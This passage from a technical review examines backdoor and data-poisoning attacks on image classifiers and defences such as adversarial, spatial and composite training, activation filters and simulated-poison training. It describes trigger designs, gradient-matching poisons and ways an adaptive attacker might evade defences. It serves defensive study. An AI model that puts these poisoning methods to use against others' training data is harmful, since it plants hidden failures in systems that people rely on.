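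In this model, the training attack increases reliance on spurious features only if they vary more than the genuine ones. A bright sticker fits this condition better than a faint overlay does. Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) adds that reliance on the spurious feature grows when that feature is easier to classify than the genuine one, and shrinks when it is harder.

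A stronger trigger isn't always better for the attacker, though. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) examines standard training in which the attacker can choose the trigger's strength in the training data but not at test time. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate peaked when the training trigger was moderately strong and declined as it got stronger. One possible reason is that the model fits very strong triggers so easily that the poisoned images have less influence on it.

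### A general trade-off or a preference for certain features?

The NeurIPS reviewers accepted that the effect was real but disagreed with how the paper presented it. One considered the explanation too preliminary because it rested on the saliency maps of an example image. Another wanted results for partly robust networks and for TRADES, to show how backdoor success changes as robustness increases. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) proposed the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and are therefore more likely to learn triggers that agree with the label.

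The narrower claim fits the later evidence better. Gao and colleagues found that the effect depends on the perturbation type and budget. It also depends on the labels, and *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) helps explain why. The paper considers dirty-label poisoning of a two-class classifier and assumes that the defender's training attack can produce the trigger.

Suppose an email filter's training data includes spam with a hidden mark and the false label "not spam". Adversarial training adds the same mark to ordinary spam but keeps the label "spam". No classifier can fit both sets of labels. With enough poison, the loss on the perturbed training data stays high, and the developer can reject the dataset. If the loss is low, the classifier resists the trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough clean data, one of these two outcomes is very likely.

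*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports an MNIST experiment with the opposite result to that of Weng and colleagues. At every poisoning rate, the backdoor succeeded every time after standard training but at most 5% of the time after PGD training. The error on perturbed training images rose from 9% without poison to 41% at the highest rate, a sign that something was wrong with the data.

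A clean-label sticker causes no such conflict, because the birds carrying it are correctly labelled. Seeing the sticker on aeroplanes too would teach the network that it does not indicate a bird, but the training attack cannot draw it there with a budget of only 8/255. The network therefore sees the sticker only on birds during training.

Adversarial training also doesn't seem to make networks more vulnerable when nobody has poisoned the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for natural backdoors, patterns that act as triggers although no attacker planted them. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks resisted these somewhat better than standard ones but were considerably less accurate. More robust networks did not always resist them better.

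A more abstract result also counts against a universal trade-off. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a watermark (a backdoor that a model's owner plants to prove ownership and that others cannot remove), a defence against adversarial examples, or an attack that fools every model an equally well-resourced defender could train. They also construct a task that allows both a watermark and a defence, so one does not always exclude the other. Their theorem concerns what is possible with given computing resources, and does not predict what PGD training will do to a poisoned network.

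### Filters that look for unusual activations

Weng and colleagues also tested how their attack affects other backdoor defences. Two of these try to remove poisoned images before the final training run. Both methods first train a network on all the data and record its activations, the values its neurons take for each image. The spectral signatures method then removes the images whose activations deviate most from the average for their class. Activation clustering splits a class into two groups and removes the suspicious one.

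The table shows the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that were in fact poisoned.

| Filter | Attack and training | 5% poison | 1% poison | 0.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | False labels, standard | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Correct labels, PGD | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering | False labels, standard | 100% | 100% | 5.58% |
| Activation clustering | Correct labels, PGD | 48.2% | 9.59% | 5.01% |

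At these three rates, the poison makes up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class. Both filters therefore did about as well against the clean-label attack as removing images of that class at random. With 5% poison, the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time after either filter.

On ImageNet, activation clustering reduced the attack success rate from 65.4% to 11.9%, but apparently because it also removed so many clean images. The share of clean target-class images that the network recognised fell from 38% to 8%.

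The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so it can't show how much of the failure is due to adversarial training. An aeroplane falsely labelled as a bird already stands out among the birds, but a correctly labelled bird with a sticker shares most of its features with other birds and might escape the filters after standard training too. One reviewer also objected to the claim of "breaking a defense", because the attacker had not adapted the attack to the filters.

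Other detectors take advantage of robust training. In *AEGIS*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) also found that attackers can plant backdoors in adversarially robust models, and that these backdoors leave traces in the models' features. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), AEGIS uses the robust model to generate images of each class, then examines how their features cluster. It needs no examples of the trigger, but it doesn't work on standard models.

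### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for patterns that could act as triggers. It then adds these patterns to images from all classes and trains the model further, so that the model stops associating them with the target label. However, it often fails to reconstruct complex triggers from ordinary networks.

In experiments by Weng and colleagues, adversarial training seemed to remove this weakness. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in the standard network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the PGD-trained one. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 96.3% to 39.8% in the standard network and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the adversarially trained one. The pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered from the adversarially trained ImageNet network partly resembled the real trigger.

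This comparison has the same flaw as the one for the filters, because the standard networks were trained on falsely labelled images and the robust ones on correctly labelled images. The simple sticker provides little further evidence, since Neural Cleanse reduced its success rate to 2.3% or less in every network. Still, the visible resemblance suggests that a robust network's gradients make the trigger easier to find. Weng and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to resist both kinds of attack.

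### Filtering first, then adversarial training

Manoj and Blum showed that, under their assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is statistically equivalent to filtering enough poison out of the data. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) put a similar idea into practice in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Their method, A-ABL, detects a strong trigger by its robustness.

A-ABL first trains a network normally on all the data for 20 epochs. It then attacks every training image with five gradient steps and a budget of 2/255. The attack changes the network's prediction for most clean images, but the network still assigns the attacker's label to images with a strong trigger. A-ABL removes the images that resist the attack, using a cut-off based on the distribution of losses, and trains a new network with PGD on the rest. It does not need a set of trusted images.

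Zhao and Wressnegger tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 10% of the training images. The table gives the attack success rate for each part of the defence.

| Attack | PGD training only | Filter only | Filter, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Trojan (patch) | 100% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
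| IAB (stripes that vary by image) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 3.4% | 100% | 2.6% |
| SSBA (invisible pattern that varies by image) | 7.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 3.6% | 98.6% | 3.3% |

PGD training failed against the patches but stopped the faint triggers, even though those images had false labels. The filter stopped the patches but failed against the faint triggers. Combining the two mattered against IAB, where the filter reduced the poison from 10% of the images to 0.32% of those remaining. That was still enough to plant the backdoor in ordinary training, but not in PGD training.

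On average, the full method reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%, compared with 59.2% for PGD training alone. Clean accuracy was 82.9%, half a point lower than with PGD training alone, and adversarial accuracy was 47.2%, half a point higher. The filter with ordinary training kept clean accuracy above 93%, so adversarial training causes almost all of the loss in clean accuracy. A developer who cares only about backdoors could choose a defence that loses less. Anti-backdoor learning, an earlier method, had 88.5% clean accuracy and an average attack success rate of 11.2%, although the WaNet attack still succeeded 55.8% of the time.

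Against WaNet with 20% poison, the combination still left the attack with a 14.3% success rate, and clean accuracy fell to 72.2%. WaNet adds two decoy images for every poisoned one, so it had altered 60% of the training set. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test an adaptive attack, such as one with a trigger weak enough to pass the filter but strong enough to survive PGD training.

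## Matching the perturbation to the trigger: the tests of Gao and colleagues

In the tests by Zhao and Wressnegger, PGD training stopped faint triggers that covered the whole image, but it did not stop patches. Gao and colleagues had reported the same difference in a 2022 preprint, along with a type of adversarial training that does stop patches. Their 2023 journal article on the experiments includes more attacks and some different settings.

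Gao and colleagues started from Weng and colleagues' finding that PGD training had made a sticker backdoor more effective. They suspected that earlier studies had tried too few perturbation types and budgets.

### Patches, overlays, waves and warps

Gao and colleagues divide triggers into patches and whole-image triggers. Their main patch was a 3-by-3 checkerboard of black and white pixels, which they added to correctly labelled images of the target class. They also used the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which makes the poisoned images hard to classify before adding the patch to all four corners. Developers usually flip and crop training images at random. When Turner and colleagues did this, a patch in one corner became almost useless, but the attack with four copies succeeded more often than it had without flipping and cropping. The journal article adds the Trojan attack,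 which creates its patch by working backwards from a network's neurons.

The blended attack mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image:

x̃ = (1 − α)x + αt

Here t is the second picture, in most of the tests a drawing of Hello Kitty, and α sets how visible it is. With α = 0.1, a pixel value of 50 under a trigger value of 250 becomes 45 + 25 = 70. The sinusoidal attack, which appears only in the journal article, adds a wave to the pixel values, producing faint stripes across the image. WaNet bends the image slightly along a smooth field and uses this distortion, rather than an added pattern, as the trigger.

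In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the poison made up 0.5% of the training set (250 images) for the checkerboard and label-consistent attacks, 1% for the Trojan and sinusoidal attacks, and 5% for the blended attack and WaNet. The network was always ResNet-18, a standard convolutional design.

### Changing pixel values or moving pixels

Spatial adversarial training moves pixels instead of changing their values. The attack gives each position in the image a small displacement, and that position takes its colour from the displaced point. As in PGD, the attack uses the gradient to find displacements that raise the loss. A penalty discourages movement, and the budget limits how far the transformation may depart from one that leaves the image unchanged.

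The smallest spatial budget in the tests was 0.025. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as they do in common image software, a displacement of 0.025 is 0.4 of a pixel in a picture 32 pixels wide. Even this small shift greatly reduces the contrast of a checkerboard, because the software mixes the values of two pixels when the displaced point falls between them. A black pixel next to a white one becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 255 = 102, and the white one becomes 153, so the contrast between them drops from 255 to 51. A pixel-value attack with a budget of 8/255 could reduce it only to 239.

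In a smooth area of sky, the same displacement changes almost nothing because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Random cropping leaves the patch's pattern intact because it moves the patch as a whole. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that spatial attacks work by distorting the patch, and their pictures of attacked images show badly damaged checkerboards.

### A rise and then a fall

Both versions of the paper report that the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often as the pixel-value budget rose to 12/255, where the success rate was 100% and clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate was close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Gao and colleagues therefore call Weng and colleagues' earlier finding incomplete.

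Few developers would accept that loss of accuracy to remove a backdoor. The drop in the backdoor's success rate also may not carry over to other data. On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues' sticker still worked about 70% of the time at the same perturbation budget.

Spatial training with a budget of 0.025 brought the checkerboard trigger's success rate close to zero, with about 85% clean accuracy, and larger spatial budgets did not bring the backdoor back. Spatial training also worked against the label-consistent and Trojan attacks.

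In the journal article's tests, spatial budgets of 0.025 and 0.05 were enough over a range of poisoning rates when the poisoned images had correct labels. With false labels, the defence needed a budget of 0.075, and it still failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. Gao and colleagues argue that attackers will rarely control so much data, and they cite an attack that needed only 0.01%. Spatial training at 0.05 also made attacks with checkerboard triggers from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels much less successful.

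### The ranking reverses for whole-image triggers

Pixel-value training with a budget of only 4/255 was enough against the blended attack. In the preprint, it cut the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 87.17%. Spatial training reduced the success rate only to about 80% in the preprint, and in the journal article it could not remove the backdoor even with a budget of 0.1. The trigger is a drawing with large areas of one colour, which looks much the same after a shift of less than a pixel.

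The journal article also varies the overlay's strength, α. Pixel-value training at 8/255 removed nearly all of the backdoor for α up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2. The sinusoidal trigger was harder to stop. Pixel-value training needed a budget of 12/255, at which clean accuracy was about 78%, and spatial training did not work.

Every type of adversarial training that Gao and colleagues tried worked against WaNet. They take this as a warning to people who design attacks, since a small perturbation may destroy a trigger that nobody can see.

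Zhao and Wressnegger independently checked the pixel-value half of these results, using a budget of 8/255. The table gives the range of attack success rates after PGD training on two datasets beyond CIFAR-10: GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

| Triggers | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patches and stripes (BadNets, Trojan, label-consistent, IAB) | 69.6–100% | 97.7–99.9% |
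| Faint whole-image triggers (Blend, SSBA, WaNet) | 2.0–13.7% | 3.3–4.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the faint triggers began to lose their effect at a budget of 2/255. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test spatial training, so only the tests by Gao and colleagues support the claim that it stops patches.

### Does the trigger have to lie inside the ball?

A natural explanation for these results is that adversarial training stops a trigger if the training attack could have produced it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), make this idea exact. Take the test images that don't belong to the target class. The backdoor risk R_bd is the share of them that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. The adversarial risk R_adv is the share that at least one allowed perturbation can push into a wrong class. If adding the trigger is itself an allowed perturbation,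 then

R_bd ≤ R_adv

because every image that the trigger sends to the target class also counts towards the adversarial risk.

This inequality gives less protection than it seems to. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the inequality would allow a backdoor that works on about half of all inputs. The real backdoor risk can also be far below the limit. In an example Wei and colleagues give for Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between the two risks was 96 percentage points.

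The blended attack shows that adversarial training can stop a trigger that lies outside the ball. A 10% blend can change a pixel value by up to 25.5, much less than the 255 possible with a patch but more than six times the budget of 4/255 that stopped the attack. The change reaches 25.5 only where one image is black and the other is white. If the drawing and the photograph differ by 80, the blend changes the pixel by 8, which is still twice the budget.

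Part of the answer may be that the training attack can change both poisoned and clean images. If the overlay has a strength of 8, the attack can weaken it by 4 on a poisoned image and add a copy with a strength of 4 to a clean one. The same pattern then appears at the same strength in both, with the attacker's label on the poisoned images and the correct labels of other classes on the clean ones, so it no longer predicts the label. On this reasoning, a budget of half the trigger's strength would be enough.

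The defence may need even less than half. The journal article also reports success against the blended attack with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows a change of only 2.3 per value on the 0–255 scale, well under half of 8. The training attack seems to need only to make the trigger less useful to the network than the picture itself.

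None of this explains why the checkerboard failed at 16/255, and Gao and colleagues don't offer an explanation. A white pixel that the attack darkens by 16 is still nearly white, and Weng and colleagues' account implies that the network should rely more on a trigger that survives the attack as other features are lost. Perhaps 250 stickers among 50,000 images are too few for a network to learn when it already struggles with common features. Consistent with this, Zhao and Wressnegger found that PGD training works better against patches when the poisoning rate is low.

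### Random noise, mixup and CutMix

Searching for harmful perturbations takes time, so Gao and colleagues tested whether random ones would work. For the checkerboard, they transformed the training images at random, and for the blended attack, they added random noise. The figures in this table come from the preprint. Random and adversarial perturbation sizes are on different scales, so the fairest comparison is between rows with similar clean accuracy.

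| Trigger | Perturbation during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | None | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, spatial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard | Random, spatial, 0.05 | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| Checkerboard | Random, spatial, 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Checkerboard | Random, spatial, 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Checkerboard | Random, spatial, 0.2 | 63.92% | 14.23% |
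| Blended | None | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Adversarial, pixel values, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random noise, 0.05 | 91.70% | 88.82% |
| Blended | Random noise, 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Random noise, 0.15 | 83.28% | 23.38% |
| Blended | Random noise, 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

At about 84% clean accuracy, the checkerboard attack succeeded 44.98% of the time after training with random perturbations and 3.03% of the time after adversarial training. For the blended attack, at about 87% clean accuracy, the rates were 56.86% and 4.56%. Random perturbations do weaken both backdoors, but they have to be so large that they reduce accuracy more than adversarial perturbations do, and they never weaken the backdoors as much.

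The journal article repeats the comparison for the blended attack with a different kind of noise, which raises or lowers every pixel value by exactly the budget. Training with noise of 16/255 and adversarial training with perturbations of 4/255 both gave a clean accuracy of about 87%. The attack succeeded 30.96% of the time after training with noise and less than 5% after adversarial training.

The journal article also tested two popular forms of data augmentation. Mixup averages two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. Other researchers had reported that both weaken backdoors, and both can count as a simple kind of simulated poisoning, the subject of the next section. In the article's tests, they weakened the checkerboard when its labels were correct, but not nearly enough when the labels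 were false. Spatial training was the better defence in both cases.

### Composite adversarial training

A developer who suspects poisoning usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two perturbation types in composite adversarial training. In the journal article, each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images.
2. For each image x, search for the displacements w* within the spatial budget that raise the loss most.
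3. Mix these with random displacements τ to get w̃ = βw* + (1 − β)τ, and apply the result to the image. Call the new image x′.
4. Search for the change u* to the pixel values of x′, within the pixel-value budget, that raises the loss most.
5. Mix u* with random noise v from the same budget to get ũ = βu* + (1 − β)v, and add ũ to x′.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the final images with their original labels.

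The article's formula for the fifth step adds the change to x instead of x′. This must be a misprint, because the formula as printed would discard the spatial change.

Gao and colleagues call the random part relaxation and use it to recover some clean accuracy. Suppose the pixel-value budget is 4/255, β is 0.8 and the adversarial change to a pixel is +4. If the noise is also +4, the pixel moves by 4. If the noise is −4, the pixel still moves in the harmful direction, but only by 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4.

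When Gao and colleagues tested each perturbation type separately, β = 0.9 raised clean accuracy by one or two points and hardly affected the defence. At β = 0.6 the defence failed in most cases. For the composite method they chose β = 0.8, which gave slightly better clean accuracy than 0.9 or 1.

The preprint has no relaxation and uses smaller budgets, 2/255 for pixel values and 0.025 for displacements, compared with 4/255 and 0.05 in the journal article. These are the preprint's attack success rates. Images with the checkerboards or the random patch had false labels this time.

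| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, composite | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 3 by 3 | 100.00% | 2.60% | 99.72% | 1.61% |
| Checkerboard, 2 by 2 | 100.00% | 1.83% | 99.65% | 0.57% |
| Random patch | 98.54% | 1.40% | 96.45% | 0.46% |
| Label-consistent | 88.64% | 0.18% | 98.71% | 0.04% |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 98.47% | 3.74% | 94.45% | 6.69% |
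| Blended, random pattern | 100.00% | 5.48% | 99.91% | 22.88% |
| WaNet | 95.04% | 1.82% | 96.03% | 5.94% |
| Average | 97.24% | 2.44% | 97.85% | 5.46% |

The method lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.89% to 56.18% on CIFAR-100. Zhao and Wressnegger also object to the computation that two searches per image require.

Both perturbation types were necessary, because each one alone failed to stop some of the attacks. Gao and colleagues could replace the pixel-value part with an ℓ2 attack, or with one that limits the change in a network's internal features, with similar results. They could not replace the spatial part, because without it the defense failed to stop patch attacks.

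In the journal article, composite training lowered the success rate of nearly every attack on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. The exception was the sinusoidal attack, which it greatly weakened but did not stop. These tests used poisoning rates between 0.2% and 5%. When 5% or 10% of the training images carried a patch, composite training weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues also ran the method on ten classes of ImageNet, with 5% poison and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, and describe the results as competitive with those of other defences.

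They then plotted the networks' internal features. The poisoned images formed a separate cluster after ordinary training but not after composite training.

### Comparison with other defences

The preprint compares composite training with four other methods. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the network a little further. Neural attention distillation repairs the network using a second network as a guide. Both methods need a set of clean images. Differentially private training limits the influence of each image by clipping its gradient and adding noise. Anti-backdoor learning picks out likely poison early in training and later makes the network unlearn it.

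| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 60.29% | 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20% | 7.77% | 61.80% | 20.80% |
| Differentially private training | 70.74% | 75.51% | 23.24% | 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48% | 61.16% | 64.32% | 45.09% |
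| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 56.18% | 5.46% |

Composite training had the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets. A developer with some clean images might still prefer neural attention distillation, which was 6.6 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94.28% with anti-backdoor learning, while Zhao and Wressnegger measured 0.37%. The poisoning rates, 1% and 10% respectively, probably explain much of the difference, though Gao and colleagues also changed one of the method's settings. The method relies on the network learning the poison before anything else, which happens only when there is plenty of poison. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that it identified 95% of the poisoned images when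 they made up 5% of the training set, but only 2% when they made up 0.3%. The comparison by Gao and colleagues is therefore a fair guide for low poisoning rates, but at high rates anti-backdoor learning improves and composite training gets worse.

### A weak adaptive attack

The preprint includes an attack by someone who knows that the developer uses adversarial training. The journal article leaves it out. The attacker chooses a patch t and a target label y_t but never puts the patch into the training set. Instead, the attacker makes small changes δ to correctly labelled images of the target class, so that a network trained on them will respond to the patch later:

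min over δ of Σ L(f_θ(x + t), y_t)

where θ is the result of adversarial training on the altered images. Gao and colleagues approximated the solution with a shortcut called gradient matching. They adjusted δ until training on the altered images pushed the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on patched images with the target label would. Their search took 250 steps and retrained its stand-in network four times along the way.

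The table gives the attack success rates on 1% poison.

| Largest change to the poisoned images | Ordinary training | Pixel-value training, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that they failed to break adversarial training, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. The result is weak evidence of the defence's strength, because the attack failed more than half the time even against ordinary training. A simple visible patch, which requires no knowledge of the defence, already defeats pixel-value training at 8/255, so a capable adaptive attacker should have done at least as well. They also did not try the attack against spatial or composite training, the methods they recommend against patches.

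A plain white square might be a more effective trigger against composite training. Most of the patches in these tests were checkerboards, which are unusually easy to blur. A displacement of 0.4 of a pixel would change only the edges of a 5-by-5-pixel white square, and changing its pixel values by at most 4/255 would barely darken its centre.

An attacker can also strengthen the trigger after training. Turner and colleagues poisoned images with a faint patch that changed pixel values by only 16. Whenever this patch worked on more than 20% of test images, the full black-and-white version worked on nearly all of them. Their models had ordinary training, but the result suggests that a stronger trigger might also raise the attack success rates that remain after adversarial training, such as the 22.88% for the random overlay on CIFAR-100.

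### Newer triggers and other networks

Attackers now need much less poisoned data than in these experiments. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) spread a faint checkerboard over the whole image, raising and lowering alternate pixels by 10 on the 0–255 scale. They derived the pattern with a formula instead of training a network to find one. Photographs are mostly smooth, so a pattern that flips at every pixel stands out from their natural variation. With only 20 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, all correctly labeled, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time.

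By the reasoning above, composite training should work against this trigger. A displacement of 0.4 of a pixel along a row would reduce the pattern's strength from 10 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and a pixel-value attack could draw most of the pattern on images of other classes. This is a prediction from the geometry and may be wrong, because the sinusoidal trigger, another faint pattern with correct labels, was harder to remove than its faintness suggests.

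Grond, the attack in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, gives less reason for confidence. Its trigger is a single adversarial perturbation that works on many images, and Grond withstood pruning and fine-tuning defences better than 12 earlier attacks did. One of these defences, I-BAU, fine-tunes a finished model in a way that resembles adversarial training. However, Grond's attacker supplies the trained network, and during training repeatedly prunes the neurons that respond most to the trigger, so that the backdoor spreads over the whole network. Someone who can only add images to a dataset can't do this.

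Zhao and Wressnegger also tested their combination of filter and PGD training on three other convolutional architectures. The blended attack and WaNet succeeded less than 3% of the time on all three. Since the filter let both triggers through on ResNet-18, PGD training was probably the main reason the attacks failed here too.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, may be harder to defend. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), defences that work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on transformers. However, a recent method by Guo and colleagues did work on a transformer. It uses 100 trusted images to compute a typical feature vector for each class. During training, it leaves out images whose label differs from the class of the nearest vector, and makes the network unlearn images that lie far from the trusted ones.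 On a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

On ResNet-18, the method kept clean accuracy above 91% and attack success below 2% against three kinds of trigger, at poisoning rates of 0.3% and 5%. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training. An attacker with full knowledge of the method could still defeat it, and it offers no protection against adversarial examples. But a developer who has 100 trustworthy images and is worried only about backdoors would lose far less accuracy with it than with composite adversarial training.

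## Training on simulated poisons: the method of Geiping and colleagues

PGD, spatial and composite training all perturb an image to raise the loss on that same image, as an attack on a trained model would. A poisoner instead changes some training images so that the model later misclassifies other images. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against such attacks in a workshop paper and a longer paper, both titled *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). Their algorithm turns part of each training batch into poisons directed at the rest of the batch, then trains the network to classify both parts correctly.

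### The attacker's two-level problem

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a test image x_t and a false label y_adv, then adds a small perturbation Δᵢ to a few training images. The attacker wants to find

min over Δ of L(θ(Δ), x_t, y_adv)

where θ(Δ) = the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) over the training set

The first line is the attacker's goal, and the second is the victim's ordinary training on the poisoned data. The labels yᵢ stay correct, and Δᵢ is zero for every image the attacker does not change.

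In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker controls only the perturbation and the defender controls only the parameters θ. In data poisoning, both sides try to determine θ. The defender wants parameters that classify x_t correctly, while the attacker wants parameters that misclassify it and can influence them only through the training images.

This makes the worst case very hard to compute. To evaluate one set of poisons exactly, the attacker would have to train a network on it from start to finish. A defender training against the worst possible poisons would have to solve the attacker's whole problem again after each update to θ. Geiping and colleagues avoid this by treating the current parameters as fixed and poisoning one batch at a time, which requires a quick way to make poisons.

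### Feature collision and gradient matching

Feature collision places poisons next to the target image in feature space, and a newer version, bullseye polytope, arranges them so that the target lies near their centre. Both work best when the victim keeps the network's feature layers fixed and trains only the last layer. If the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the features change during training and both attacks become much less effective.

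Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed gradient matching for networks trained from scratch. An attacker who could add the target image to the training set with the false label would succeed easily, because each training step would push the parameters towards that label. Gradient matching produces the same push with correctly labelled images. It minimises

1 − cos( ∇_θ L(θ, x_t, y_adv), Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) )

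where the sum runs over the poisons. These gradients show how the loss responds to the network's parameters, whereas the gradients in FGSM and PGD show how it responds to pixel values. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and the mislabelled target would give the gradient (3, 4). Poisons whose gradients add up to (6, 8) match its direction perfectly, so training on them moves the parameters in the direction the attacker wants. If they add up to (4, −3), the cosine similarity is zero and the poisons don't help the attacker. The method compares only directions because the length of the gradients varies greatly during training.

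Geiping and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on the poisons reduces the attacker's loss as long as the gradients stay well enough aligned and the training steps are small. The attack needs one trained network and about as much computation as one epoch of training. They estimate that the earlier MetaPoison attack, which simulates several training steps for each change to the poisons, used as much computation as 8,893 epochs. Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, where the attackers altered 0.1% of the images by at most 8/255.

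### One batch, step by step

The defence runs this kind of attack inside the training loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Put each image in the poison group with probability s, the split probability, and otherwise in the target group.
3. Choose a false label for the target group.
4. With the network's parameters fixed, perturb the poison group so that training on it would push the network towards the false label for the target group.
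5. Discard the false label and give every image its true label again.
6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on both groups.

With 128 images in a batch and s = 0.75, about 96 images go into the poison group and 32 into the target group. Real attackers usually poison images from the class whose label they want the target to receive. The algorithm therefore uses the most common label in the poison group, say "dog", as the false label, so that the group contains as many such images as possible. It then perturbs the 96 images until their gradient resembles the one the 32 targets would produce if they were labelled "dog". Finally, the network trains on the perturbed images together with the correctly labelled targets, and learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

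Gradient matching leaves the target group unaltered, so about a quarter of the batch consists of ordinary images. PGD training usually perturbs every image, which may be one reason it loses more clean accuracy.

Geiping and colleagues describe their method as a generalisation of adversarial training. If the simulated attack only raises the loss on each image's own label, the algorithm reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

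### Why five steps can replace 250

A real attacker takes 250 steps to optimise the poisons, but the defence takes only five per batch. The attacker must prepare the poisons in advance, without knowing the network's starting parameters, and the poisons must keep working as the network changes. The defender knows the current parameters and needs poisons for only a single update. Weak poisons may be enough for the defence because the network is trained on new ones in every batch.

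The full 250 steps would also take too long. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman measured 15 minutes for an ordinary 40-epoch training run and about two hours for one with simulated poisons at s = 0.5. If five attack steps per batch account for all the extra time, 250 steps would take almost four days.

### Results against eight attacks

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence mainly on CIFAR-10, with s = 0.75 for targeted poisoning and s = 0.5 for backdoors. The table gives the attack success rates from the workshop paper.

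| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Simulated poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| Gradient matching (a variant) | Last layer | 95% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Whole network, already pretrained | 75% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs (the original feature collision) | Last layer | 100% | 15% |
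| Convex polytope (an earlier version of bullseye) | Last layer | 90% | 40% |
| Patch trigger | Whole network, from scratch | 87.4% | 12.9% |
| Hidden trigger (absent from the training images) | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% |

Most of these figures come from 20 trials, each with a new target and a newly trained network. Each targeted poisoning trial either succeeds or fails, so one success adds five percentage points to the success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time, so the zeros do not show that the defence always works. But the drop from 18 successes to none for gradient matching is far too large to be due to chance.

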